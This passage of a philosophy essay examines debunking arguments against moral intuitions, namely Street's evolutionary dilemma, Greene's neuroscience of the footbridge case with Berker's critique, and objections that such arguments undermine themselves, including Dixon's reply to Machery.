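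More recent versions of the argument avoid such a sweeping principle. On these versions, moral intuitions give us prima facie justification, but we lose it when we learn that we can explain the intuitions fully without supposing them true. This fits the measure of support better, because if moral facts make no difference to what people find intuitive, people are just as likely to have a given moral intuition whether it is true or false. The argument then depends on what causes our moral intuitions.

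### What natural selection would have us value

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, suggests that evolution is the main reason people in very different cultures think that they should return favours and help their own children before strangers. People could have thought the opposite, but creatures who felt drawn to attack their offspring or run off cliffs would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also protect their young and help those who have helped them. Street thinks that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response. If we had evolved like social insects, we might have cared about our own survival only when it was useful to the community. She admits that the details are speculative.

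Her target is realism about value, the view that some claims about value are true independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Realists must say whether natural selection had any connection with these independent truths, and Street thinks that both answers cause trouble:

- If there was no connection, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive by luck, but most of our values are probably mistaken.
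- If there was a connection, presumably our ancestors survived better because they could recognise what was truly valuable. Street thinks this is poor science. We can explain why parents who felt they should feed their children had more descendants without adding that they were right. The feeling worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

Street concludes that realism is mistaken, rather than our values, and that what is valuable ultimately depends on what we value. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's form of realism avoids her original dilemma, because it doesn't include the claim that our attitudes track the truth, but still faces another version of the dilemma.

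If Street is right about the causes, agreement on such values gives a realist very little evidence, because everyone's values were shaped by the same influence. Her argument has less direct force against Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters as much as another's, since natural selection would hardly have favoured equal concern for strangers. A realist might say that people reached this principle by reasoning, which can correct for evolution's influence. Street answers that we can assess values only by relying on other values, so if evolution distorted the values we started with, it also distorted those we use to correct them. This is a serious problem for anyone who derives Sidgwick's principle from the thought that our own good matters. It is less clear that our ability to notice an inconsistency, or a distinction made without a reason, comes from the same source as those values.

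Realists have also tried to show that natural selection could have led us to true beliefs about value without our recognising them as true. David Enoch starts from the claim that survival is usually good. Natural selection would lead creatures to value what helps them survive, so if survival is in fact good, their beliefs about value will tend to be true. Knut Skarsaune argues similarly from the claim that pleasure is usually good. Philosophers call these third-factor replies, because a third thing, such as the goodness of survival, connects our beliefs with the truth. They are one answer to the Benacerraf-Field challenge in ethics.

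Critics say that these replies beg the question, because "survival is good" is the sort of belief that Street put in doubt. Enoch can answer that scientists rely on perception when they explain why perception is reliable. But suppose intelligent insects had evolved to believe that dying for the hive is the highest good. They could assume that it is, note that natural selection led them to believe it, and conclude that they were reliable. This kind of argument would vindicate almost any creature's values, so it gives us little reason to trust our own. It also doesn't change the measure of support, since our ancestors would have come to value survival whether or not it was good. Third-factor replies show that realists who already trust some of their values can explain how they came to have true ones, but someone who has come to doubt those values needs another reason to trust them.

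### Brain scans and the footbridge

Street's argument applies to intuitions about value in general. The psychologist Joshua Greene made a narrower argument against intuitions about rights and duties that conflict with producing the best results. In 2001 he and his colleagues began asking people about moral dilemmas while scanners measured blood flow in their brains as a sign of activity. The first two experiments had nine participants each, and a later one added 32. Berker (2009) describes the studies in detail in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*.

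Greene's team wanted to find out why most people approve of turning the trolley but not of pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. They sorted about 40 moral dilemmas into two groups. "Personal" dilemmas, like the footbridge, involved an action likely to cause serious bodily harm to particular people, other than by redirecting an existing threat. The rest, like the trolley driver's, were "impersonal".

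Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several brain areas associated with emotion, including the amygdala, while impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning and working memory. In the personal dilemmas, people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of the harmful action and 5.0 to disapprove. Greene concluded that emotion drives our intuitions about duties, that a calmer weighing of harms and benefits drives utilitarian judgements, and that people who approve of pushing the stranger have to overcome an emotional reaction. He and Peter Singer argued that we should therefore discount the intuitions about duties and keep the utilitarian judgements.

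Berker finds flaws in the evidence. Activity in the posterior cingulate, another area associated with emotion, accompanied utilitarian answers to the personal dilemmas. The response times also combine answers to very different questions. One personal dilemma asks whether an architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. People can reject that at once, which lowers the average time for disapproval but is not evidence about the footbridge case. Berker thinks a proper analysis of the response times does not support Greene's prediction. But other findings do support a role for emotion. For example, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is associated with emotion, approved more often of the harmful action in personal dilemmas.

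Berker's main objection would apply even if the evidence were perfect. A scan can show that an intuition involves emotion, but not that the emotion is misleading. Fear of a growling dog, for example, is often a good guide. To discount the intuition about the footbridge, Greene and Singer must also claim that it responds to something morally irrelevant, such as physical closeness. That claim is a further moral intuition, and Berker argues that their case depends entirely on it. If closeness doesn't matter, we can criticise the verdict by comparing cases, without brain scans.

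The way Greene's team defined "personal" makes this problem worse. Under their definition, a harm is personal only if it does not come from redirecting an existing threat. Many philosophers think the driver's action is more acceptable than the push because the driver redirects an existing threat. If people's brains respond to this difference, they may be responding to something that matters morally.

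The need for a further intuition does not always defeat an argument like Greene's, because some intuitions are much harder to doubt than others. In one study Berker mentions, people were more willing to approve of pushing the stranger after watching a funny clip from *Saturday Night Live* than after a dull documentary. To conclude that their verdicts are unstable, we need to assume that a comedy sketch can't change what a person on a footbridge may do. Utilitarians and their opponents both accept this assumption, but they disagree about whether it matters that the stranger is pushed rather than hit by a redirected trolley.

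### Arguments against intuition that rest on intuition

Bealer and Pust raise a more general objection to arguments of this kind. A critic of intuition needs some principle about justification, such as that we shouldn't trust unreliable sources. We can't learn such a principle through perception or memory, and people usually accept it because it seems true on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore requires that the critic not support his principle with the kind of intuition he is attacking, and that the principle not count as unjustified by its own standard. A critic of *all* intuitions cannot easily meet these conditions.

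Dixon (2024), in *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, uses this objection against Machery's argument for largely giving up the method of cases. Dixon asks how Machery could know that unreliable judgements are seriously defective and that philosophers should avoid them. Many epistemologists agree with these claims, but Dixon thinks they reached their views partly by considering the sort of cases Machery distrusts. Machery also gives everyday examples, such as that it would be foolish to decide what to believe by tossing a coin, and that if most of the eggs in a box are rotten, it is reasonable to throw out the whole box.

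Dixon replies with other everyday examples. Ashley, a singer, can name a note by ear 45 per cent of the time, so she is unreliable but remarkably skilled. In an experiment by John Turri, people read about Alvin, who is very bad at remembering directions but correctly turns right on his way to a pharmacy. Seventy-seven per cent said he knew that he should turn right. Dixon takes this to show that Machery's assumptions are not obvious to ordinary people, whose answers Machery uses against philosophers.

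These examples only partly undermine Machery's argument. Ashley has a rare ability, but a piano tuner still shouldn't take her word for a note. Alvin has a bad memory in general, but his friend gave him good directions and he may have remembered these well. Machery also never distrusted everyday judgements. He objects to unusual cases that separate features which normally go together. He can accept ordinary advice like "Don't settle questions by tossing a coin" without a theory of what justification must always be. Dixon argues that Machery needs a rule without exceptions, since otherwise some unreliable verdicts could escape it. But a few exceptions wouldn't make it sensible for philosophers to rely on the whole class of verdicts. Dixon's objection succeeds if Machery claims to know a necessary truth about justification, but a more cautious version of his argument can probably survive it.

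We can use our eyes to discover that a stick that looks bent in water is straight. This doesn't make us distrust our eyes altogether, and relying on them doesn't commit us to believing that the stick is bent. In the same way, people can use some intuitions to criticise others. Whether such criticism undermines itself therefore depends on whether the critic's principle belongs to the class of intuitions he is attacking.

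| Argument | What it attacks | What it assumes | Does it undermine itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harman's, in its general form | Every belief we don't need to explain our experiences | A principle about justification | Yes |
| Conciliation about every topic | Confidence in anything that peers reject | A principle about disagreement, which peers reject | It seems to |
| Street's | Claims about value that are independent of our attitudes | Evolutionary science, and a view about what undermines a belief | Only if reasons for belief have the same problem |
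| Machery's | Verdicts about unusual cases | Everyday advice about unreliable methods | Probably not, if he claims no more than that |
| The argument from reading order | Verdicts that change with the order of two stories | That the order doesn't affect what is right | No |

The conciliatory view faces a problem because Christensen and Kelly are peers who disagree about it, so a conciliator should apparently become less confident that she ought to conciliate. She could exempt her own principle, but she would have to explain why. Fanselow accepts that intuitions about justification, including those he used to support his own principle, need further support just as moral intuitions do. This seems reasonable, since someone can give a principle some weight without being certain of it.

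It is also unclear how widely Street's argument applies. The handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the common response that if evolution rules out realism about reasons for action, it also rules out realism about reasons for *belief*. Any reason to accept Street's conclusion would then depend on our attitudes too. She could accept that result, since she argues against realism and not against all reasoning, but a realist who used her argument only against moral reasons would have to explain why it doesn't also apply to reasons for belief.

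A sceptic such as Sextus can argue against intuition without defending any principle of his own. He can borrow his opponent's intuitions about justification and argue that intuition fails by those standards. This is a problem for defenders of intuition, but it doesn't help critics such as Machery, who want us to trust experiments instead. They need a positive view about what makes evidence good, which Sextus would be content to do without.

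Dixon allows that narrower attacks on particular cases might avoid self-defeat, but thinks they would show only that philosophers should be careful. Yet such an attack can seriously weaken an argument that rests on one of those cases. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give us a lifetime of pleasant experiences without our knowing that they were unreal. Most people wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers have concluded that pleasure isn't all that matters in life. But when Felipe de Brigard asked people to imagine that they were *already* in the machine, they were unwilling to leave. They may prefer to stay where they are. If so, they would refuse to plug in even if pleasure were all that mattered, and their refusal would be little evidence that anything else does. This conclusion assumes that a liking for the familiar is a poor guide to what makes a life good. That assumption may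 be an intuition too, but pointing this out can't save the verdict about the machine, because the experiment doesn't call that intuition into question.
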